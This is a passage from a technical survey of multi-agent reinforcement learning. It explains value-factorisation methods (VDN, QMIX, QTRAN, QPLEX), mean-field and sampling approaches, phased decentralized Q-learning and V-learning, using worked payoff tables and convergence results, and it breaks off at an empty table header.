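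Training updates all the individual values using one shared error. If two agents' values are 3 and 4 and the team earns 10 in a game that then ends, the error is 10 − 7 = 3. In a table with a learning rate of 0.5, both values rise by 1.5, and their sum becomes 10. Independent learners would each have moved their own value towards 10. The update needs only the sum of the agents' values for their chosen actions and the sum of the best values they expect next. In a tabular version, each agent could therefore broadcast two numbers per step without revealing its action.

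Subtracting the others' values also removes noise. Suppose ten agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the team reward is the sum of their choices. An independent learner's own choice changes the reward by 1, but the other nine agents' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. Once VDN's values are correct, their sum equals the team reward, so none of this noise remains. In Sunehag and colleagues' tests, VDN did much better than both individual learners trained on the team reward and a single learner that controlled every agent.

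### A payoff table that a sum cannot represent

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, give a one-shot game in which both agents receive the amount in the cell:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If joint values are sums of individual values, (A, A) and (B, B) must have the same total as (A, B) and (B, A), because both pairs of cells use the same four individual values. Here the totals are 8 and −24, so no sum of individual values fits.

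If the agents try all nine joint actions equally often, the sum with the smallest squared error assigns −6.22 to (A, A), −3.56 to the four cells whose reward is 0, and −4.89 to the remaining cells. The agents therefore avoid A. The best-fitting sum ranks each agent's actions by their average rewards, which are −5.33 for A and −4 for B and C. An independent learner with a random partner ranks them the same way, so VDN has the same weakness here as the learners in the penalty game, even though its training used both agents' actions.

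Son and colleagues trained three methods on this game for 20,000 steps of random play:

| Method | Learned value of (A, A) | Joint action it chooses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −5.42 | (C, B) | 0 |
| QMIX | −8.08 | (B, C) | 0 |
| QTRAN | 8.00 | (A, A) | 8 |

### QMIX: any increasing function

VDN needs a sum only so that each agent can find its part of the best joint action alone. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that any function that never decreases when an individual value rises has the same property:

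∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX computes the total value with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so if every agent picks the action with its highest individual value, no other choice can raise the total. During training, a second network generates these weights from the full state, so the same individual values can combine differently in different states. After training, the designer discards both networks, and each agent acts using only its own.

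Rashid and colleagues illustrate the gain with a game of two steps. Agent 1 first chooses which of two payoff tables the agents will face. In one, every joint action pays 7. The other is:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

The best-fitting sum gives (B, B) a value of 6.5, and VDN learned 6.51, so it chose the safe table and earned 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and earned it. An increasing function can fit the other table exactly. For example, if the agents' values x and y are each 0 for A and 1 for B, the total x + y + 6 × max(0, x + y − 1) is 0 for (A, A), 1 for (A, B) and (B, A), and 8 for (B, B). This total never falls when x or y rises.

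An increasing function still requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever the others do. In Son and colleagues' game, A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to anything else, so QMIX cannot represent it either. QMIX learned about −8 for every cell involving A, the average of those five payoffs, and about 0 for the rest. Another increasing function fits slightly better. It gives (A, A) a value of 8 and every other cell −6, for a total squared error of 288 instead of 320, and it would have led the agents to choose A. The restriction therefore does not fully explain the wrong choice, because training also settled on a worse fit than the restriction allows.

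In StarCraft II battles with three to nine soldiers, each controlled by an agent that saw only what was in range, independent learners failed to win consistently on any map. VDN won most battles on two maps with identical soldiers, but on the two largest maps with mixed types it did worse than a simple script in which every soldier attacks the nearest enemy. QMIX performed best of the three learning methods. Removing parts of QMIX showed that it needed both the state information and the non-linear mixing on the mixed maps, but not always on the others.

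### QTRAN and QPLEX: only the best action has to agree

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that QMIX's form may not fit every problem. Son and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, the individual-global-max condition. It requires that the joint action made up of each agent's own best action be the best joint action, and does not otherwise restrict the joint values. In a single state with one best joint action, individual values that meet this condition always exist, because each agent can assign 1 to its part of that joint action and 0 to its other actions.

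QTRAN learns the joint value with an unrestricted network that takes every agent's action as input, and learns individual values alongside it. When every agent sees the full state, the sum of the individual values must equal the joint value at the agents' chosen joint action and be at least as large everywhere else. In the payoff game, QTRAN learned individual values of 3.84 and 4.16 for action A, which sum to 8. For (A, B) the sum was 6.13, although the true payoff is −12. The error is large but harmless because 6.13 is still less than 8.

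The QTRAN paper also reports tests on a predator–prey game in which at least two predators had to catch a prey together and a lone catch brought a penalty. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. One version of QTRAN learned to hunt at every penalty, but the other had still not earned a positive score at the highest penalty when training ended.

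QTRAN enforces its condition only through penalties during training, so the learned values may violate it. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, built the condition into the network. Write V_i for agent i's highest individual value and A_i for the difference between the value of its chosen action and V_i, which is zero or negative. Then

Q_tot = Σ_i V_i + Σ_i λ_i(s, **a**) A_i, with every λ_i > 0

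The weights λ_i may depend on the whole joint action. In the payoff game, let the V_i add up to 8, and let A_i be 0 for playing A and −1 for B or C. At (A, B), only agent 2 departs from its best action, and a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. At (B, B), both depart, and weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. Because the weights are positive and no A_i is above 0, no joint action can have a value above 8. Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX, with flexible enough networks, can represent every joint value that meets the individual-global-max condition.

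A harder version of the game pays 6 for (B, B) and (C, C). In tests on this version, QPLEX and QTRAN found (A, A), but VDN and QMIX did not. A variant of QMIX from *Weighted QMIX* (2020), which gives good joint actions more weight when fitting the values, also found it. All the methods learned from uniformly random play, so the test shows what they can represent but not whether they would try (A, A) often enough when learning in the usual way.

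Averaged over 17 StarCraft II tasks with 2 to 27 agents, QPLEX's median win rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than that of every other method tested. QTRAN came last despite its success in the small games. The weighted variant did about as well as QMIX overall. These rankings date from 2020 and exclude later methods.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in a game with two states, two agents and random exploration, the values VDN and QMIX learned grew without limit, while those of QPLEX and QTRAN settled. Small one-shot games cannot reveal this problem, which can arise when a poor fit in one state enters the target for another and learning amplifies the error.

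### Critics that see every action

MADDPG's critics do not restrict the form of the joint value, so they could store all nine payoffs of Son and colleagues' game correctly. But each policy update still changes only one agent's action. If both agents start at random, A is worth −5.33 on average and B and C are worth −4, so both policies move away from A. Once an agent's partner has stopped playing A, switching to A lowers the payoff by 12.

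MADDPG, the algorithm from Lowe and colleagues, takes the other agents' actions from a different source in each of its two updates. The critic's target uses the actions that slowly updated copies of the others' policies would take next. The policy update uses the others' actions from stored rounds, so an agent improves its policy against what its partners did in the past. MADDPG also works when agents have different rewards, where a single team total such as QMIX's has no meaning.

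### Replacing the others by their average

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach for large groups, in which an agent tracks what its neighbours do on average. The neighbours are the agents it interacts with directly, and the designer decides who they are. The derivation begins by assuming that agent i's value is an average over its m neighbours, each of which affects it separately:

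Q_i(s, **a**) = (1/m) Σ_k Q_i(s, a_i, a_k)

Each neighbour's action can be written as a list with a 1 for the action it took and 0 for the others. With two actions, up is (1, 0) and down is (0, 1). If three of four neighbours go up, their average action ā is (0.75, 0.25). Each neighbour's action is this average plus a deviation, a_k = ā + δ_k, and the deviations add up to zero.

Now expand the value around the average:

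Q_i(s, a_i, a_k) = Q_i(s, a_i, ā) + (slope at ā) · δ_k + (a remainder due to curvature)

Averaged over the neighbours, the slope terms cancel because the deviations add up to zero. This leaves

Q_i(s, **a**) ≈ Q_i(s, a_i, ā)

The error is at most M, a bound on how sharply the value function curves, and it can be zero when the set of actions is finite. For example, suppose up is worth 4, down is worth 0, and three of four neighbours choose up. A linear function gives their average action, (0.75, 0.25), a value of 3, which equals the mean over the four neighbours. The approximation therefore depends mainly on the initial assumption that neighbours act separately and that equal actions have equal effects.

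The learner then updates Q_i(s, a_i, ā) with its own reward and a value for the next state, as in the methods of the 1990s. To calculate that value, it must predict its neighbours' average action in the next state. Yang and colleagues compute the average action that the neighbours' current policies produce, recalculate the policies in response, and repeat.

Their small example has nine agents on a 3-by-3 grid whose edges wrap around, so each has four neighbours. Each agent faces up or down and earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 as the number of neighbours facing the same way rises from zero to four. One agent starts with a value of 0.82 for facing down when all its neighbours do. It faces down with them and earns 2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value rises to about 0.94. The agent's table has ten entries, one for each pairing of its two actions with the five possible averages of its neighbours'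 actions. A table over the separate actions of the agent and its four neighbours would have 32.

The 2020 survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as a modification of Nash-Q. The convergence proof needs the same strong condition to hold in every stage game encountered during learning, but Yang and colleagues report that learning converged in practice without it.

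### When the average fails

An average of the neighbours' actions does not record who did what. Suppose agent 1 earns 10 for matching agent 2's action and nothing for matching agent 3's. If agent 2 goes up and agent 3 goes down, agent 1 earns 10 by going up. If they swap, it earns 0. The average is the same in both cases, so if they are equally common, agent 1 learns a value of 5 for going up, which is wrong in both. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handles the milder case where the neighbours fall into a few known types by tracking an average for each type. With one type per neighbour, this restores the full joint action.

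The average may also be out of date. Agents choose simultaneously, so in the rule restated in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent responds to its neighbours' average action from the previous step. If a hundred drivers choose between two roads each day and all take whichever was emptier the day before, they will all switch roads every day. Some randomness in their choices dampens this, and the delay matters less when the average changes gradually.

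Finally, the average covers only the neighbours' actions, so Q_i(s, a_i, ā) still depends on the full state s. If every agent has its own state, the number of possible values of s grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Sampling a few of the others

Work since 2024 also averages states, but over only some of the agents. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* (2024) studies one global agent, such as a dispatcher, whose decisions affect n identical local agents. Its method picks k of the local agents and applies mean-field learning as if they were the whole system. When the global agent acts, it observes k local agents chosen at random.

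Because the local agents are interchangeable, the learner only has to count how many of them are in each state. With three states, there are 501,501 possible sets of counts for 1,000 agents and 231 for a sample of 20.

*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the local agents choose actions as well. It proves that, with high probability and enough training samples, the learned policy falls short of the best one by no more than

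r̃/(1 − γ)² × √( (n − k + 1)/(2nk) × L ) + 4/√k

where r̃ is a bound on the reward per step and L is a logarithm that grows slowly with k. The gap shrinks roughly as 1/√k, as the error of an opinion poll does, so halving it takes about four times as many sampled agents. The total number of agents hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample.

The guarantee is weak at practical sizes. With 1,000 agents, a sample of 100, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and ten local states and five actions for each kind of agent, the formula gives a gap of about 42, but no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The bound supports the rate of improvement but is little help in judging how good a sample of 100 is. In the simulated battle of *Mean-Field Diffuser*, however, samples of 100 were enough.

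*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends sampling to agents that affect each other to different degrees. A function called a graphon gives the strength of influence between any two agents, and the average weights agents by that strength. The main term of the error bound again shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size.

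*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) proves a bound of the same order for the global agent's best response. The goal is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much if it alone changes its policy. For a team, this is a weaker goal than the best joint policy, as the climbing game showed.

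## 2005–2021: learning from one's own actions while the others hold still

Independent learners face the moving-target problem because the other agents keep changing their policies. If all the agents keep their policies fixed for a while, each faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem applies again.

### Learning in phases

Arslan and Yüksel (2017), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, built an algorithm on this idea. Each agent observes the state, its own action and its own cost. (Control engineers usually minimise costs, which are negative rewards, so the maximum in Q-learning becomes a minimum.) The agent does not need to know that other agents exist. It has a baseline policy that names one action for each state, and it learns in long phases:

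1. During a phase, the agent follows its baseline policy, except that with a small probability it takes a random action.
2. After every step, it applies the ordinary Q-learning update to its table of states and own actions. The learning rate depends on how often it has tried that action in that state during the current phase.
3. When the phase ends, it lists every policy whose action in each state is within a small tolerance of the best learned value.
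4. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise, it still keeps it with a fixed probability, called inertia, and switches to a random policy from the list with the remaining probability.
5. It resets its table and starts the next phase at the same moment as everyone else.

### One phase of a small game

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, tested their methods on a game with two agents, two states and a discount factor of 0.8. Both agents pay the same cost:

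| State | Both play A | Both play B | Different actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Costly** | 10 | 13 | 10 |

If both agents play A in the low-cost state or both play B in the high-cost state, the next state is low-cost with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it is high-cost with probability 0.95. The best plan is for both to play A in the low-cost state and B in the high-cost state, accepting a cost of 13 once to avoid repeated costs of 10.

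Suppose that agent 1 starts with the policy "always A" and agent 2 with "always B". In the cheap state, agent 1 plays A, pays 3 and usually lands in the costly state. Once its lowest value there is 38.5, the target is 3 + 0.8 × 38.5 = 33.8. On the rare occasions when the agents stay in the cheap state the target is 28.2, and the average is 33.5. After a long phase with very little exploration, the two tables are:

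| State | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | 33.5 | 31.5 | 11.4 | 36.6 |
| **Costly** | 40.5 | 38.5 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

Agent 1's best reply is to play B in both states. Agent 2 should play A in the cheap state, and its action in the costly state makes no difference because agent 1 never plays B there. Each agent has found its best reply to the other without observing the other's actions.

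Exploration distorts these values slightly, because each agent learns a best reply to a partner that sometimes acts at random. If agent 1 took a random action on 10% of steps, agent 2 would learn a value for B about 0.8 higher than for A in the costly state, although the two are equally good against agent 1's baseline policy. The tolerance in step 3 lets an agent treat such near-ties as ties, and Arslan and Yüksel's theorem requires both the tolerance and the exploration probability to be small.

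### Why an agent should sometimes stay put

If both agents now switch to a best reply, agent 1 plays B in the cheap state and agent 2 plays A, so they have swapped actions and still do not match. The same thing happens after every later phase. Without inertia, the pair never coordinates, even though each agent computes its best reply correctly.

With an inertia of one half, there is a 50% chance after each phase that only one of them switches, and then the two policies fit together. Taking the learned values as exact, the pair ends in one of three equilibria:

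| Where the pair settles | Chance | Expected cost from the cheap state | Expected cost from the costly state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A when cheap, B when costly | 30% | 7.4 | 19.4 |
| Always A | 20% | 11.4 | 43.6 |
| Always B | 50% | 31.5 | 38.5 |

Inertia works less well in large groups. If ten agents all want to switch and each stays put with probability 0.5, the chance that exactly one switches is about 1%. Raising the probability of staying put to 0.9 increases this chance to 39%, but an agent that wants to switch then waits ten phases on average.

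Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for weakly acyclic games. In these games, from any set of deterministic policies, some sequence of switches leads to an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. At each switch, one agent moves to a best reply that improves its own result. The game may contain cycles of such switches, as long as each cycle has a way out. All games in which the agents share one objective are weakly acyclic, as are many others in which their interests roughly agree. Rock-Paper-Scissors is not, because its only equilibrium requires randomising.

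In a weakly acyclic game whose states are all reachable from one another, the agents are at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the phases are long enough. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the policies settle permanently with probability 1. A second algorithm in the same paper compares the baseline with one randomly chosen alternative in each phase. It covers a larger class of games because an agent can escape a cycle by switching to a policy that is better but not best.

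### How long a phase has to be

The theorem does not give a phase length, so Arslan and Yüksel measured its effect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The state is a noisy record, wrong 30% of the time, of whether both agents cooperated in the previous round. The game has two equilibria. In one, both agents always defect, and in the other each cooperates when the record is good and defects when it is bad. They ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting points, alongside an ideal process in which agents know their best replies exactly:

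| Steps per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium | Share of phases matching the ideal process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

Phases of a hundred steps were usually enough to bring the agents to some equilibrium, but matching the ideal process took phases hundreds of times longer, even though each agent had only four values to learn. With long phases the agents typically settled after a few updates, so they needed only a few phases rather than a thousand. A larger state space needs longer phases, since an agent must try each of its actions in every state several times before each policy change.

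The agents also have to switch at the same time. If agent 2 switched halfway through agent 1's phase, agent 1's table would mix the values of two different problems. The survey *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) describes the common schedule as an implicit form of coordination. The agents don't share their actions, but they must be given the same schedule.

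### Finding the best joint policy

In the example, the agents ended in a poor equilibrium 70% of the time. No agent can improve on it by changing its own policy alone, much like the learners stuck at (b, b) in the climbing game. Yongacoglu and colleagues add a test that each agent can run using its own costs. At the end of each phase, the agent adds up the learned values of its baseline policy over all states. In the example, this score is 26.8 for the best joint policy, 55 for "always A" and 70 for "always B". When all agents share one cost, the best joint policy has the lowest score for everyone, so each agent can recognise it without knowing what the others are doing.

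The agent compares its score with an aspiration level, which is the lowest score from a window of recent phases plus a small tolerance. If its score is at or below that level, it behaves as before and only rarely tries a random policy. Otherwise, it tries random policies much more often. The group therefore leaves bad joint policies faster than good ones. The window has to be finite so that the agent can forget a score that noise may have made too low for any policy to reach again.

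Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the agents follow the best joint policy with probability as close to 1 as desired. The guarantee holds for teams and for games in which one set of joint policies is best for every agent. According to the paper, it was the first such guarantee for learners that see only the state and their own actions and costs in a game with random state changes.

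The proof starts from an idealised version in which the agents know whether they are at the best joint policy. If each of n agents has m policies, tries a random one with probability e when satisfied and always does so when dissatisfied, the share of phases away from the best joint policy is at most

ne / (ne + m^−n)

The two-state game has n = 2 and m = 4. For e = 0.01, the formula guarantees the best joint policy in 76% of phases, and the agents followed it in 78% of phases in a simulation with phases of 5,000 steps. For e = 0.001, the figures are 97% and 95%. In another version, the designer fixed the aspiration level at 30, between the best score of 26.8 and the next best of 55. The agents replied to each other with inertia instead of searching purely at random, and with e = 0.001 they followed the best joint policy 98% of the time.

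The term m^−n is the chance that n agents searching at random all pick their part of the best joint policy in the same phase. With four policies each, two agents have a one in 16 chance, and ten agents would need about a million phases on average, or five billion steps at 5,000 steps per phase. A joint-action table for the same ten agents, with two actions each and two states, has only 2,048 entries. In this worst case, hiding the others' actions saves memory but requires far more experience. Best replies can make the search much shorter in an easy game, but the general guarantee does not rely on them.

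### Two speeds instead of phases

Phases of this kind cannot handle a game like Rock-Paper-Scissors, because the agents hold deterministic policies. For two players with opposed interests, agents can replace the phases with two learning rates. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a rule that Sayin and co-workers published in 2021, in which a player sees only the state and its own actions and rewards. Each player keeps a value q_i(s, a_i) for its own actions and a separate state value v_i(s), and updates both:

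q_i(s, a_i) ← q_i(s, a_i) + (α / π_i(a_i | s)) [ r_i + γ v_i(s') − q_i(s, a_i) ]

v_i(s) ← v_i(s) + β [ Σ_a π_i(a | s) q_i(s, a) − v_i(s) ]

Here π_i(a | s) is the probability that the player takes action a in state s. The player computes these probabilities from q_i by Boltzmann exploration, as Claus and Boutilier's learners did, but with a low, fixed temperature.

Dividing α by the action's probability makes all the actions' values move toward their targets at the same average rate. With α = 0.01, the value of an action taken 10% of the time moves a tenth of the way to its target at each update, and the value of one taken 90% of the time moves about a ninetieth of the way, so both move an average of a hundredth of the way per step. Leslie and Collins showed in 2005 that this correction makes independent learners converge in two-player one-shot games with opposed or identical payoffs, provided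 their values stay bounded. The learners settle near an equilibrium rather than at one, because Boltzmann exploration always leaves some probability on inferior actions.

The second learning rate extends this result to games with many states. Both rates shrink as the player revisits a state, but β shrinks faster. If α is 1/k^0.6 and β is 1/k at the k-th visit, then after 10,000 visits α is about 40 times as large as β. The state values and the payoffs of each stage game therefore hardly change while the players learn to play it. The opponent's policy keeps changing, unlike in the phased method, where the other agents' policies stay fixed for a time.

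The two players' true values sum to zero, but their estimates may not during learning, so the stage games can temporarily be non-zero-sum. The proof shows that the sum of the estimates shrinks to zero, after which each state value follows the minimax value of its stage game. Littman's minimax-Q needs the opponent's actions and a linear program to compute that value. These players need neither, and they don't have to know that their interests are opposed. The running average of each player's strategies approaches equilibrium.

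With five actions per player and γ = 0.9, the survey's formula bounds the error in the state values by roughly 680 times the temperature. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, state values lie between −10 and 10, so a temperature of 0.01 gives a nearly useless bound of 6.8 and a temperature of 0.001 gives 0.7. If the temperature falls towards zero at a suitable rate, the players can reach an exact equilibrium, but this requires stronger conditions on how the game moves between states. The guarantee covers only two players with opposed interests and does not include a learning speed. In 2022, Ozdaglar and colleagues listed shared-interest games, learning times and large state spaces as open problems.

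### Independent deep learners

Independent Q-learners did badly in the QMIX experiments on StarCraft II, but independent learners trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, did much better. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues had each PPO agent estimate values from its own observations, and these agents matched or beat leading methods that learn a joint value function. The experiments suggested that the PPO agents coped better with changes in their team-mates' behaviour. PPO discourages large policy changes in a single update, so each agent's team-mates change gradually, which has some of the effect of a slow learning rate.

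The benchmark may also have required little information. *SMACv2* (Ellis et al., 2022) showed that on many of the benchmark's maps, policies given only the elapsed time could win some battles. Good results on these maps are therefore weak evidence that agents can do without each other's actions in tasks such as the climbing game.

Recent theoretical work no longer requires agents to have either opposed interests or a shared goal, but it accepts a weaker kind of equilibrium. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) measures how much better, on average, the agent with the most to gain would have done by playing one fixed policy throughout. This gap is zero at a coarse correlated equilibrium. In experiments on four small games, including a congestion game and a three-player public-goods game, the gap shrank every time, even when the agents received only partial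 feedback. Every state in these games comes up with probability at least 0.05 whatever the agents do, so the experiments do not test whether agents can find states that are hard to reach.

### When an agent sees only part of the state

Except for the StarCraft agents, the learners in this section observe the full state. This is realistic when one sensor can broadcast the state to every learner. Yongacoglu and colleagues cite a surface covered with tiny air jets that push an object along. An overhead camera reports the object's position to every jet's controller, and each controller runs ordinary Q-learning on its own action. In a warehouse, though, a robot may know its own position but not the other robots' positions.

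Q-learning can still converge in that case. In *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, Kara and Yüksel (2024) prove that it does if the agent keeps taking every action in every perceived state (whatever it treats as the state), and if the average cost and the frequencies of the next perceived state converge over time. The limit is the optimal Q-table for an artificial decision process made from those averages. This process may differ from the real one.

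For example, suppose a junction is blocked on every other step and a robot cannot see whether it is. The penalty for entering is 10 when the junction is blocked and 0 when it is free, and the penalty for waiting is always 4. A robot that explores at random times learns an average penalty of 5 for entering and 4 for waiting, so it always waits. A robot that remembered the pattern could enter on the free steps and wait on the others, for an average penalty of 2. The first robot's table has converged and is correct on average, but it leads to a worse policy.

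Kara and Yüksel describe a phased algorithm for several such agents. At the end of a phase, each agent compares the learned cost of its own policy with the best value in its table. If the two are close in every perceived state, it keeps the policy. Otherwise, it may switch to a random one, possibly one with randomised actions. If the two are close for every agent, the group is at what they call a subjective Q-learning equilibrium. No agent's own averages give it a reason to change, though better information might.

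The algorithm reaches such an equilibrium with high probability if one exists and the agents can get there by a sequence of changes in which only dissatisfied agents switch. An equilibrium is known to exist when every agent sees the global state, in some games with many interchangeable agents, and in some symmetric games. Kara and Yüksel do not settle the general case, so with arbitrary partial views there may be no stable outcome for independent Q-learners to reach.

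The problem becomes easier if the agents do not influence each other's states. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies games in which only the rewards depend on all the agents. If the others keep their policies fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem whose rewards are averages over the others' states and actions. The game must also have a potential, a single function that improves whenever one agent improves its own result. Each update moves an agent's policy only part of the way towards a better one, a method that earlier work had shown to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in potential games.

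## Since 2020: learning state values without the others' actions

The convergence theorems for phased learners and for learners with two learning rates do not specify how much experience agents need. Since 2020, researchers have studied this question in terms of sample complexity, which here means the number of episodes needed to find an approximate equilibrium. An episode lasts H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. An equilibrium is accurate to within ε if no agent can raise its expected total reward by more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

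### Two players: the product or the sum

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, by Bai, Jin and Yu, starts from a gap between the best known method and the theoretical lower bound for two-player zero-sum games. If the players have A_1 and A_2 actions, the best method at the time needed a number of episodes proportional to A_1 × A_2. The lower bound, the minimum number any method needs, grew only with A_1 + A_2. With 1,000 actions each, the product is a million and the sum is 2,000.

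The lower bound comes from single-agent learning. If player 2 has only one action, player 1 faces an ordinary decision process, which takes at least about H³·S·A_1/ε² episodes to learn. Swapping the players gives the same bound with A_2 in place of A_1. Nobody knew whether two players who each had several actions also had to try every pair of actions.

Bai and colleagues first improved Nash-Q. Their version keeps two tables of joint-action values, one deliberately too high and one too low, and the gap between them narrows as a joint action is repeated. For the next state it computes a coarse correlated equilibrium by linear programming, which avoids the hard search for a Nash equilibrium. It needs H^5·S·A_1·A_2/ε² episodes, so the number of episodes now grows in proportion to S instead of S², but still in proportion to the product A_1·A_2.

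Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, made the number of episodes needed depend less on episode length. Their version of Nash-Q needs H³·S·A_1·A_2/ε² episodes, a bound that holds once it has collected enough data, and uses no more memory than a table of joint-action values. For more than two players, the bound contains the product of all the action counts. Reducing the dependence on episode length cannot remove this product, because the agents still have to try every joint action.

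Bai and colleagues removed it with a second algorithm that stores no joint-action values. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended this algorithm to any number of agents and improved its bound.

### Regret

V-learning relies on a method for a simpler problem, the adversarial bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of A actions and sees only that action's payoff. An adversary sets the payoffs and may change them every round, so past payoffs need not predict future ones. The learner's regret is the difference between its total payoff and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. A learner can guarantee low regret, even though it cannot guarantee a high total payoff.

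In the coordination game, two agents each receive 10 if their actions match. Suppose that over ten rounds, agent 1's partner plays the first action seven times and agent 1 earns 50. Always playing the first action would have earned 70, so agent 1's regret is 20, or 2 per round. Agent 1 cannot calculate its regret because it never saw its partner's actions. A good bandit algorithm nevertheless keeps the regret per round close to zero in the long run.

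Bai and colleagues' algorithm works with losses, which are high when payoffs are low. After each round, the learner divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing the action it played, and records a loss of 0 for every other action. If it plays an action 20% of the time and the loss is 0.5, it records 2.5 in one round out of five and 0 in the others, which averages 0.5. The recorded losses are therefore correct on average for every action, including those the learner rarely tries. The learner then makes each action's probability proportional to e^(−η × recorded loss), where η sets how strongly it reacts.

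In the version that V-learning uses, the average regret after t rounds is at most √(H·A/t), up to constant and logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. The bound depends on the learner's own number of actions, A, but not on the adversary's, and it holds for every sequence of payoffs.

### One round of V-learning

Each agent keeps three things for every state s and step h: a state value V_h(s), a count of its visits, and a bandit algorithm that holds the probabilities of the agent's own actions. At each step, it does the following:

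1. It draws an action from the bandit algorithm for the current state and step, and observes its own reward r and the next state s'.
2. It raises the visit count to t and updates the state value:

   V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t [ r + V_h+1(s') + β_t ]

If the result exceeds H + 1 − h, the largest reward still obtainable, the agent uses that limit instead.
3. It passes the loss (H − r − V_h+1(s'))/H for the chosen action to the bandit algorithm, which adjusts its action probabilities.

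The learning rate is α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t). With H = 10, it is 0.1 at the hundredth visit, ten times the rate 1/t that would average all the targets equally. Early targets contain poor estimates of the next state's value, so the larger rate gives recent ones more weight. The bonus β_t, which shrinks as visits add up, makes the agent overrate states it knows little about and therefore explore them.

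Suppose H = 10 and an agent visits a state at step 3 for the twelfth time, so that α_t = 0.5. The state's current value is 4, the reward is 1, the next state's value is 6 and the bonus is 1. The target is 1 + 6 + 1 = 8, so the state's value rises to 6. The bandit algorithm receives a loss of (10 − 1 − 6)/10 = 0.3.

None of these steps uses another agent's action, reward or strategy. With ten agents and five actions each, for every state and time step an agent stores one value, five probabilities and a few counters, while a joint-action table has 9,765,625 entries.

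### Why the others' actions are not needed

For agent 1, the other agents are the adversary. Whenever agent 1 visits a state, their current strategies determine the average reward and next-state value each of its actions would yield. These averages change from visit to visit because the other agents are learning. The bandit guarantee holds however they change, so after many visits agent 1 has done nearly as well as if it had always played the best single action against the same sequence of strategies.

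An independent Q-learner estimates what each of its actions is worth now, and these estimates go out of date when its partner changes. V-learning averages the results of everything that has happened in the state, and this average stays correct when the partner later changes. The agents then replay that history to produce a policy.

In a game with one state, replaying means picking a past round at random and having every agent use the strategy it used then. If the record of a game of Chicken contains the three outcomes other than the crash equally often, a random draw from it is the signal described earlier, which is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In general, if every agent's regret is at most ε per round, no agent can gain more than ε by refusing to take part in the replay.

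With several states, the replay has to trace how the value estimates were built. The value of a state at step 1 was computed from the values that step-2 states had at the time, and these came from still earlier play. Jin and colleagues' agents therefore start by drawing a random episode, say number 600. They then draw one of the earlier visits to the current state, with more weight on recent visits. If that visit took place in episode 570, they all use their action probabilities from that episode. At step 2, they draw from the visits to the new state before episode 570, and so on.

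The proof shows that, with high probability, each agent's estimate V_1 is at least as high as anything the agent could earn by deviating from the replay, because the bonuses cover both its regret and the randomness in its samples. The estimate is also close to what the agent earns by taking part in the replay, since the bonuses shrink with experience. So the agent has little to gain from deviating, even with a strategy that remembers the whole episode.

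### How many episodes

V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium within

H^5 · S · A / ε²

episodes, where A is the largest number of actions that any single agent has. Jin and colleagues compare this with H^4·S²·(A_1 × ... × A_n)/ε² for a 2021 method by Liu, Yu, Bai and Jin that estimates the rules of the whole game. Here are the two formulas for H = 10, 100 states, five actions per agent and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. They leave out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison means anything:

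| Agents | Estimating the whole game | V-learning | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
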